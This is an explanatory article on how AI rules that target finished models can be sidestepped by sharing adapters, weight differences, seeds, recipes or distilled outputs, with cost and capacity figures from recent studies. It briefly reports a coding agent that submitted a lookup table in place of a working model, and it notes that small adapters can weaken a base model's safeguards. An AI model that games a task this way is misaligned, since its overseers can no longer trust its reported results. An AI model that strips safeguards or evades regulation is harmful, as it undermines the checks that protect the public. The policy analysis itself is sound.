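# How AI rules can be avoided by distributing adapters, weight differences and recipes instead of models

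## What a model is made of, and what a rule can attach to

Splitting, in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), means distributing parts of a model, or instructions for making it, instead of the model itself, so that no single item or actor triggers a rule. It gets around rules that apply to a finished model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and puts extra duties on its developer. Someone who sends a friend a small add-on file or a page of training instructions has not sent a model in the usual sense, but the friend may still end up with one. That could take ten minutes, or a year and several million dollars. How serious the gap is depends on how much the sender provides and how much the recipient has to add.

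### From data to download

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Its weights store what it has learned as long tables of numbers, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed afterwards. A file of weights cannot run without an architecture, which specifies the exact calculations and where each number is used in them, and software to perform the calculations.

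Olmo 3 is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, published nearly everything that went into it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights, trained on 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers and computer code. The weights start as random numbers. The training program shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this until the budget or the data runs out. Olmo 3's main run took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one heavy on mathematics and code and the other on long documents.

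The result, Olmo 3 Base, is good at continuing a text but much worse at answering questions. It is a base model, meaning an existing model that somebody then modifies with further training or an add-on. The institute fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on much smaller, specially chosen data. It used worked examples first, then pairs of better and worse answers, then problems with checkable solutions. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that fine-tuning and the original training use the same basic operations and differ only in amount, data and effect. A drafter who wants to treat the two differently therefore has to choose where to draw the line.

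Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out how to correct the weights. The main Olmo run stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. People disagree about what else to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for including abandoned branches and repeated computation, since a developer could otherwise hide much of the work.

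The institute then put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes Olmo 3 an open-weight model. This is hard to undo because, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes, people who already have a file can still pass it on after a platform takes it down. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

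Suppose a chemistry teacher fine-tunes Olmo 3 into a tutor and wants to share the result. The obvious way is to upload all 32 billion weights, about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, but there are several others.

The teacher could have left the base model unchanged and trained a small set of extra numbers to run alongside it. The file holding these numbers, called an adapter, changes the base model's behaviour but does nothing on its own. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stays small by storing the change to each large table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables.

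Or the teacher could subtract the base model's weights from the tutor's and publish only the weight difference. Anyone who adds it back to the base model gets the tutor. In 2023, several research groups released their modified versions of Meta's LLaMA this way.

A third way is to publish only the recipe, meaning the code, the settings, the list of data and the order of the steps, without any learned numbers. The recipient then does the training. Chance enters at several points in such a run. A computer draws its "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a short number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws again. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe extending an earlier model to images and sound. The new entries in the model's tables began as random numbers. They also froze the list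 of datasets before each stage, because a change midway would have shifted the sampling plan and made the program repeat or skip documents. *SwaFlow* (2026), a set of research models trained on the same data mix as Olmo 3, comes with the data order, from which anyone can regenerate the text behind any training step. A seed or a data order specifies one run of a recipe, but by itself it contains nothing that the model learned.

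The last way is distillation, which doesn't need the cooperation of the tutor's developer. Someone asks the tutor thousands of questions and trains another model on its answers. Only ordinary text passes from one model to the other.

### Four places to attach a rule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the basic problem of regulatory design as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations. There are four things a drafter could base that decision on.

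- An artifact, meaning a finished object with certain properties. The AI Act's presumption attaches to a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- An ingredient. The United States requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to many countries, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five that a rule of November 2026 added, among them Malaysia and Brazil.
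- An activity. The same rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- An actor. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 a US exporter has needed a licence to send such chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company receives them somewhere else.

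Real rules mix these. The data-centre control attaches to an activity, but only when the customer is a certain kind of actor.

A finished-artifact rule applies only to a complete model or output. It doesn't cover anything incomplete unless its text provides for that, and the texts often give little detail about this. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found definitions of "AI model" sparse and often derivative. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (here, the weights) and their architecture. They count an adapter as part of the model because it adjusts the model's weights and nobody uses it alone.

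That establishes that a base model with an adapter attached is one model. It seems to me less helpful for the case that matters here, an adapter distributed without its base model.

By the same test, a file that cannot produce anything alone is part of a model, not a model itself, so a rule that covers only "models" would not apply to it while it is being transferred. Sun and colleagues add that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models do not clearly define "AI model" either, so it is uncertain whether some modified models fall under the Act.

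Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base regulation on the company instead of the model, triggering duties by a property such as the company's yearly spending on AI research. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. A 10^26 FLOP threshold, such as the one in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month, would almost certainly have missed it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a model which keeps learning after release would hardly be a single fixed object.

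These are good arguments about large developers, since a company cannot escape a spending trigger by splitting its product into pieces that all come from the same company. But the trigger does not cover the chemistry teacher or an anonymous uploader with one rented chip, and much of the distribution of adapters and weight differences happens at that scale. Ingredient rules can instead cover too much. They apply before any model exists, but most ingredients other than advanced chips are text and code with many other uses.

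### Completion cost

A delivery's completion cost is what the recipient must still supply to turn it into a working model. This includes the base model, data, computation and skill, so money is only part of it. The completion cost can be assessed in any case by asking what is missing, who can supply it, and what supplying it would require.

The running times that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3 allow a rough cost breakdown. They put the whole job at about 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The base model took 47 of those days, and fine-tuning and evaluation took the other nine, which come to about $440,000 at the same price.

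| What the sender passes on | What is missing | Who can supply it | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished weights | A computer that can run them | Anyone who owns or rents one | Running costs only |
| Adapter or weight difference | The base model | Anyone, while the base model is downloadable | A download and a short calculation |
| Base model, fine-tuning data and recipe | The fine-tuning run | A team with a large cluster and some experience | Up to $440,000 |
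| All data and the full recipe | The whole of training | A well-funded laboratory or company | $2.75 million |
| A seed alone | Recipe, data and training | Someone who already has the recipe and data | $2.75 million, if they do |

The $440,000 is probably too high for a recipient with a good recipe. In the first fine-tuning step, the Olmo team did not know the best learning rate (how much each correction changes the weights), so it tried four at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Each run costs about $18,000, and a recipient whose recipe gives the best rate needs only one. The $2.75 million leaves out most of the research behind the recipe, which the team developed on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. A recipient does not have to repeat that research but still has to pay for the computation.

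That cost varies widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so very few people could directly use a complete recipe for one. They also expect the price of a given amount of computation to keep falling, so a recipe that is too expensive to use today may become affordable.

Who can supply the missing part sometimes matters more than the price. An adapter for Olmo 3 is nearly as good as the finished model because anyone can download the base model for free. An adapter for a model with private weights is useless to everyone except the model's developer. The two files may have the same size and format, so a rule based only on the file would apply equally to both.

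If the recipient needs few resources to complete the model, splitting it changes little besides the form of delivery, and there is a strong case for treating the part like the whole. If completing it takes a lot, the recipient still has to obtain something scarce, usually computation, and a rule on that resource may be effective where a rule on the finished model cannot be.

### Evasion, ordinary sharing and chosen exemptions

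A gap in a text does not show that anyone is exploiting it. Three quite different things can lie outside a finished-artifact rule.

Deliberate evasion means choosing the form of a release, or the method of development, in order to stay outside a rule. Pistillo and Villalobos give the hypothetical example of a developer who has a model just under a compute threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer fine-tunes the old one extensively. Evasion like this is hard to prove, because a developer who had never heard of the threshold might do the same to save money.

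In the open research described here, ordinary sharing is far more common than attempts to avoid rules. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides weights for the 16 models cleared for release and only recipes for another 48, so anyone who wants those 48 has to train them again. *SwaFlow* likewise includes the settings of some fine-tuning runs whose weights are private. Researchers publish recipes so that others can check their results, and people share adapters because small files are convenient. Convenience is a weaker reason to share a weight difference, which is as large as the model itself before compression. People who publish one usually do so because of the base model's licence, though they may be trying to comply with it.

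The third possibility is that the rule's drafters left something out on purpose. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the January 2025 export rule as a control on closed model weights. The rule excluded open weights by design, so exporting them did not exploit a loophole. The November 2026 chip rule also deliberately exempts qualifying recipients with US headquarters from its licence requirement for the five added countries, provided that the exporter reports the transaction.

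Lawmakers can change what a rule covers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the November rule would ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented" through remote computing in third countries. The older controls covered physical shipments, so they didn't apply to a company that rented time on a chip abroad and never received it. The new licence requirement applies both to customers who rented to avoid the controls, as some surely did, and to those who rented because that is how most companies get computing power.

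The distinction matters most when somebody proposes a remedy. Wording broad enough to cover the evader will often cover the researcher with 48 recipes too, and an assessment of the remedy should include the burden on that researcher. If lawmakers chose an exemption, better drafting will not settle whether they chose well.

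## How much of a model fits in an adapter, a weight difference or a seed

Completion cost measures what the recipient has to add, but not how much the sender's file contributes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 answer much of that second question. The file's contribution depends more on the kind of change it makes to the model than on its size. A few hundred bytes can hold most of the gain from some kinds of training in mathematical reasoning, while a large body of new facts takes at least megabytes.

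### What is in an adapter

The LoRA method comes down to one formula, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. For a large table of weights W, the modified model uses

W' = W + BA

where B and A are the two thin tables that make up the adapter and BA is their product. (Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling number.) The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A.

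If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as W. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, so the adapter can change every weight in the layer. It can't change them independently, because each row of the change is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A.

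On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and did as well as full fine-tuning or better. The recipient can keep the adapter separate, or add it to the base weights once and save the result, W'. The saved file has the same size and format as any other set of weights, so someone would have to compare it with the base model to notice that an adapter was used.

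### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Later studies were less favourable to adapters, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects several of them. Across more than 100 tasks on the small model T5-base, adapters averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning, and the gap was wider for code and mathematics. On Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 matched it when trained on instructions with answers, but not when trained on large amounts of new text. A 2022 study found that earlier reports of adapters matching full fine-tuning had often used the same data to pick the best version of a model and to score it, which inflates the score.

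*LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, made the comparison more carefully, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and adapter ranks from 1 to 512. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for every rank. Adapters worked best at a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, so testing both at one shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage. On two datasets of worked examples, high-rank adapters improved along the same curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The researchers attribute this to the adapters running out of capacity.

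Adapters attached only to the model's attention layers, which control how it draws on earlier words, did worse than adapters on the other main type of layer, even when both had the same number of weights. Not all the adapters in these tests were small. At rank 256 on every layer, the adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 0.70 billion weights, nearly 9% as many as the model itself.

The result was clearer for reinforcement learning, where even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Thinking Machines Lab had expected the result after estimating how much information such training provides. A run on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each produces 320,000 right-or-wrong results, each containing at most one bit of information. A rank-1 adapter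 for the same Llama model has 3 million numbers, far more than it needs to store that information.

*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), a smaller study of image models, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers could not distinguish the results of training a quarter of one per cent of the weights from those of training all of them. But they did only three runs per setting, and on the larger model the measured difference was 0.018 with an uncertainty of 0.060 (on a scale from 0 to 1), so the real gap could be several hundredths.

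An adapter saves much less computation than storage. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* puts adapter training at about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. The same adapter would therefore count as a much smaller modification under a rule that measures size in bytes than under one that measures it in FLOP.

### Reasoning gains from very small files

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train adapters smaller than rank 1 with reinforcement learning. The method extracts the main directions in which each of the base model's weight matrices acts, combines them using fixed random matrices, and trains only a few coefficients that control the combination. All the layers can share the same coefficients. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on hard mathematics problems.

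| Numbers trained | Size at two bytes each | MATH-500 (competition problems) | Average of six mathematics tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | – | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 15 gigabytes | 78.2% | 55.2% |

So 392 bytes produced 87% of the average gain from full training. The first and last rows come from another team's paper, so small differences are unreliable, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss. The paper's better-known result, 91% on a test of grade-school word problems called GSM8K, is less certain. The untrained model's score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table, so the gain from 13 numbers was either 15 points or fewer than four.

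Besides the 26 bytes, a recipient needs the base model, the software that extracts the directions, and the same random matrices. The 13 numbers adjust skills that the base model already has. Qwen models are a favourable case because their original training probably included similar problems. To avoid this problem, Thinking Machines Lab used a Llama model for its own GSM8K tests, and the small adapters still matched full fine-tuning.

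*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took four models trained with reinforcement learning and fitted rank-32 adapters to their base models. The adapters had only 0.27% to 0.49% as many weights as the base models, but with them the base models matched the fully trained versions on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Somebody who has modified a model through expensive training may therefore be able to distribute the change as a small file. *Tina* (2025) used LoRA with reinforcement learning on a model of 1.5 billion weights, at a cost that the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) puts at about $9. That covers only the last and cheapest part of the work, because the starting model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model.

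Small modifications can also weaken the safeguards that a developer trained into a base model.

### New knowledge takes more room

Adding facts to a model is different from sharpening a skill. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much adapters can memorize using sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn and so can only be predicted from memory. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits of information. On a tiny model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning.

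A rank-16 adapter on all the main layers of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million numbers. At 2 bits each, it could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data. This figure extrapolates from experiments on models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and it is probably an underestimate because the measured capacity was still rising when training stopped. Ten megabytes of plain English is well over a million words, which is plenty for a specialised manual or a customer database but a tiny fraction of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3.

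Tan and colleagues also attached the same adapter to a model with random, untrained weights. Once they let training adjust the scale of the model's outputs, the adapter stored slightly more than it did on a trained model (3.23 bits per number against 2.96). The adapter provides the room for facts, but the ability to do anything useful with them has to come from the base model, and no adapter in these experiments supplied it.

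How the sender trains an adapter also affects how much information it stores. The same team planted secret codes in the training data of two otherwise identical adapters. Training on worked answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so earned few rewards. Even for a code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of 1,536 guesses were right. Two adapter files of the same size may therefore hold very different amounts of information.

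*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise found that capacity is finite and grows with rank. It also found that low-rank adapters store more per parameter, and proposed dividing knowledge among many small adapters. Tan and colleagues instead found that rank 16 stored more per parameter than rank 1. The two studies used different test material, so both could be right. The disagreement hardly matters for a rule that limits the size of each file, since several small adapters can hold roughly as much as one large one.

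### When a weight difference compresses

A plain weight difference is as large as the model because full fine-tuning usually changes nearly every weight, and a small change takes up as many bytes as a large one. For a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the model and the weight difference are both 14 gigabytes.

Compressing the weight difference into an adapter after full fine-tuning often fails. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a result that capturing 90% of the variation in that difference takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. Compared with a rank-16 adapter, that means rank 160 to 1,600. For the 4,096 by 4,096 table above, rank 160 takes 8% of the original space and rank 1,600 takes 78%.

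Reinforcement learning is again the exception, because rounding erases most of the changes each training step makes to the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights did not change after a single step. Training keeps a precise copy of the weights, but the model runs on a 16-bit version with only about three significant digits. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight disappears in the rounding. A weight of 0.01 would have to move by about 0.00004, while a typical step at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003.

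The sender can then transmit only the positions and new values of the weights that changed, and the recipient overwrites those positions. For a 7-billion-weight model, the patch was 140 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, and the rebuilt model matched the original bit for bit. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured the same 99% and uses the same method.

These figures are for one step, and training takes hundreds. Small changes add up in the precise copy until they change the rounded weights. Miahi and Belilovsky cite an earlier finding that 5% to 30% of weights differ between more widely spaced checkpoints. For the 7-billion-weight model, that is 0.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of new values, before adding their positions or compressing anything. Sending a separate patch for each of 400 steps would take 56 gigabytes, four times the size of the finished model. Fine-tuning on worked examples typically uses higher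 learning rates, so more of the rounded weights change and a patch saves less space.

A patch like this contains actual values from the modified model and involves no subtraction, so a legal definition of "weight difference" based on subtracting one model from another would not cover it.

### A seed as a change to a public model

A seed can stand for a change to a model in the following way. The sender gives a random-number program a seed, and the program produces one random number for every weight. The sender scales these numbers down and adds them to the weights of a public base model. Anyone with the same base model, program, seed and scale gets exactly the same result. In symbols,

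θ' = θ + σ · ε(s)

where θ is the base model's weights, s the seed, ε(s) the random numbers that it produces, and σ the scale. A few bytes now identify a change to billions of weights. (Repeating a whole training run from a seed is a different thing, because the recipient has to redo the training.)

The trick is older than today's language models. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used it to let many computers train one network together. Each machine could regenerate the others' random changes from seeds, so it had to send only one number, the score its own change had earned. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, evolved networks of 4 million weights to play Atari games and recorded each one as a starting seed plus a list of the seeds of its mutations. The record took thousands of bytes, 8,000 to 50,000 times less than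 the network. It needed no base model, because the starting weights also came from a seed. Such and colleagues note that the method cannot compress an arbitrary network and works only for networks built this way from the start.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models with billions of weights. In each round, their program tries a set of random changes, scores each one, and moves the model by the sum of the changes weighted by score. On Countdown, a puzzle where given numbers must be combined to reach a target, a 7-billion-weight model improved from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning method they compared reached 55.1%. In principle, anyone with the base model could rebuild the final model from a list of seeds and scores. In *FeedSign*, Cai, Chen and Zhu (2025) shortened the list by recording only whether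 to step forwards or backwards along each random direction. This takes one bit per step, so 10,000 steps take 1,250 bytes if the seeds follow a known sequence.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) claim that hardly any search is needed to find useful changes to a trained model. They generate 5,000 randomly changed versions of a model, test each on sample problems and have the best 50 vote on every answer. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K from 58.8% to 76.4%. They argue that a large trained model is surrounded by many slightly different models, each better at some task, and that these become more densely packed as models grow. The method did almost nothing for a model without prior training.

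Choosing one seed out of 5,000 conveys about 12 bits of information, so fifty of them come to fewer than 80 bytes. Later evidence suggests that most of the gain does not come from the seeds. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the improvements and looked for their source. On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the fifty altered models raised the Countdown score from 66.6% to 91.7%, but asking the unaltered model fifty times and taking the majority answer gave 92.1%. On weaker models, selecting good variants still mattered.

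A single seed does much worse than fifty. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, picked the best of 1,000 random changes to the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. It scored 66.1% on GSM8K, against 61.5% for the base model, but on MATH-500 it scored 39.8%, slightly below the base model's 41.0%. The best-scoring change is partly just lucky on the test problems. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar check on 18 models, keeping the best 20 of 300 changes for each. In six of the models none of the 20 held up on fresh problems, and on average only about a fifth did. Even real gains can come partly from better formatting. In one of Gan and Isola's own GSM8K tests, 19.0 points of the improvement came from putting the answer in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems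 that the base model had got wrong.

A single seed currently seems a minor concern for rule drafters. A long list of seeds with scores is more serious, because it can record the result of real fine-tuning in a file that looks like meaningless numbers.

Seeds also depend strictly on the base model. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) says that for a seed to work, sender and receiver must share the parent network, the scale of the change, the initialisation function and the architecture. A weight difference or sparse patch depends on the base model just as strictly, since it assumes that the recipient's copy has exactly the same weights as the sender's.

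### Merging parts from different people

Two adapters for the same base model can be combined without training by adding both to its weights, giving W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. The result is the same as using one adapter whose rank is the sum of the two. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats mixing several adapters as a separate research area. Several people could each publish one part of a modification, and the recipient could add the parts together.

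Two adapters added together may not work, because each was trained without the other and both change the same weights. The seed experiments give some reason for doubt. Gan and Isola found that random changes which improve one skill tend to damage others. Dufour and colleagues tested a "model soup", which blends the selected variants into a single model. On Countdown it scored 68.4%, barely above the base model and far below the 91.7% that the same kind of variants reached by voting. This evidence is only suggestive, because random changes are not trained adapters. It does mean that the combination could perform better or worse than separate tests of each part would suggest.

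The recipient can avoid the problem by not merging. One server can keep many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request, as Thinking Machines Lab notes, and the adapter in *Tina* lets a user switch the extra reasoning on and off. Voting among fifty variants also keeps them separate, but every answer takes fifty times the computation. Gan and Isola avoided this by training one model on the fifty variants' answers, which kept most of the gain (74.9% on GSM8K, against 76.4% for voting). That training took about 2% as much computation as the search, but it produces an ordinary fine-tuned model that can no longer be described by fifty seeds.

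## Rebuilding a model from a recipe or from another model's outputs

A recipe for a whole model needs no base model, unlike an adapter, a weight difference or a seed. A recipient who has a file of another model's answers needs a base model to train on them, but can choose among many. Either way, the recipient pays for the computation and ends up with a new model. Its weights differ from the original's, and it may not be as good.

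### Why the same recipe gives different weights

A complete recipe is long. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Puro-2B* that companies releasing open-weight models generally withhold the exact training data, the order of the samples and the full state of the training run. Their own release of a 2-billion-weight model includes the training code, the data-processing code, the datasets with lists of their contents, and ten saved versions of the model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) had to specify even more for a model of 1.6 billion weights, including the shares of four public text collections, the learning rate and batch size (how much text the model processes before each correction) at every stage, a rule for skipping five steps after an abnormally large correction, and the random seed (42).

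A recipient with all of this will usually still get different weights, because computers round the result of each operation to a fixed number of digits. The order of additions therefore affects the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

Training consists largely of long sums. A GPU, the type of chip most developers train on, splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes, then combines the partial results in an order that varies between chips. An ordinary processor adds the same numbers one after another and may get a different last digit. Chips also differ in how they round a multiplication followed by an addition, and some replace numbers very close to zero with zero.

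Sharing the seed doesn't fix this. According to Donaghy and colleagues, an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each generate a different random sequence from the same seed. With standard software, the order of the training data also changes if the recipient uses a different number of GPUs. These differences start small, but each training step builds on the one before. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites research by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model. Sharing a seed for a change to a public model avoids most of the problem, because the recipient adds the random numbers only once.

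Training software often has a "deterministic" mode, which repeats a calculation exactly on the same machine. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. Getting identical results from different kinds of chip takes more work. The company Gensyn wrote a software library for this, described in *Verde* (2025), and used it to train Open-1B. The library makes every chip add numbers in the same order and computes each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. Gensyn also kept the training data in the same order for any number of GPUs. Anyone can rerun one training step on consumer hardware and check that every bit matches the published run.

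This made training much slower. On the same 48 GPUs, standard software processed about 1.14 million tokens per second. Gensyn's processed 217,500, or 169,400 when it also recorded a fingerprint of the model after every step, as the real run did. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $64,000, against roughly $9,400 at the standard speed. These figures understate the slowdown, because Gensyn did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits to save time, while the standard version used 16. Gensyn's version was 12 times slower when both used 16 bits on a single eight-GPU machine.

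Someone who only wants to pass on a model doesn't need exact repeatability. It is useful for checking that a developer trained a model the way it claimed, for example without hidden data.

### An identical copy or an equally capable one

Two models can have completely different weights and be equally good. To measure the effect of chance, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new random seeds each, and compared them with one existing run per size. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, in which the error suddenly jumped during training. The models agreed much less on individual questions, reaching about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

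Models trained from different random seeds may agree more as they get larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of such models and found that only the larger ones became more alike again late in training. The PolyPythias models are tiny by current standards, so their disagreement is probably a poor guide to models like Olmo 3.

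A recipe can also fail. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary recipe that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Five reached an error score between 19.0 and 19.7 (lower is better), while the others ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. If only those five count as successes, a recipient would need 1.6 attempts on average. Eight runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but they are a reason to treat the price of one run as the minimum cost of rebuilding a model.

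For most of these rules, whether a retrained model is as capable as the original matters more than whether its weights are the same. If lawmakers want to keep an ability away from somebody, or put duties on whoever develops it, a retrained model with that ability raises the same concern as a copied file. Matching weights matter when somebody has to prove where a model came from. A regulator's list of fingerprints of controlled files would not include a retrained model, and a developer who suspects that a rival followed its recipe can't prove it by comparing weights.

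### What reproductions have cost

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard has fallen quickly. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computation to train GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's free program nanochat can now train a model that beats GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in three hours on eight GPUs, for about $73 (Karpathy, quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or about 2.5-fold per year.

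Many of the improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed error level as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Anyone who copies the winning code benefits from that labour for free.

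Luo and colleagues applied the same approach to a more useful model. Their cheapest run to outscore Qwen2-1.5B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, cost about $4,400. Their best one, which came close to the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B, cost $6,900. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 18 days, using up to 96 gaming GPUs. They estimate that repeating two other open recipes, OLMoE and SmolLM3-3B, would cost $200,000 and $719,000, though those models differ from theirs in size. Their costs are low partly because of the hardware, which they assume costs about 31 cents per GPU-hour. The figures also exclude the experiments that led to the recipe.

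Estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that put the annual reduction at about three- to fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its sixtyfold figure by tracking the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute. That estimate relies on subjective weights for the different levels, and it would include whatever later developers learned from earlier ones. The rate strongly affects how long an expensive recipe stays out of reach. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years at the threefold rate, and in less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

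Following a recipe also takes skill, and AI agents can now supply some of it. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild three AI tools used in biology. Each agent worked offline with the training data, 12 hours on one GPU, and either the full paper about the tool or only its abstract. On a protein-design tool, the best agent averaged 101% of the original's score with the abstract alone and 110% with the paper. On a tool whose code is not public, all the agents came within 2% of the original on average, though the test was easy. None clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One agent submitted a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a working model, and another's best attempts reached about 60% of the original score but left out a common type of structure.

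The average cost per attempt was between $13 and $31. The tools are far smaller than a language model, each test covered only part of what a tool does, and the agents may have remembered published code from training. They also had the data, which is often the hardest part to get. Even so, for a small model, a capable agent and the right data can make up for a recipe that is little more than a summary. This would make it hard to draft a rule that defines how much detail makes a text a recipe.

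The best-documented attempts to rebuild a strong model followed the release of DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model's weights, six smaller models and the code to run them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys how other groups tried to fill in the missing training data and settings. Many fine-tuned an existing model on worked solutions that R1 wrote. The table shows how projects that did this with 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models scored on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition.

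| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own version | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 76,000 | 73.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
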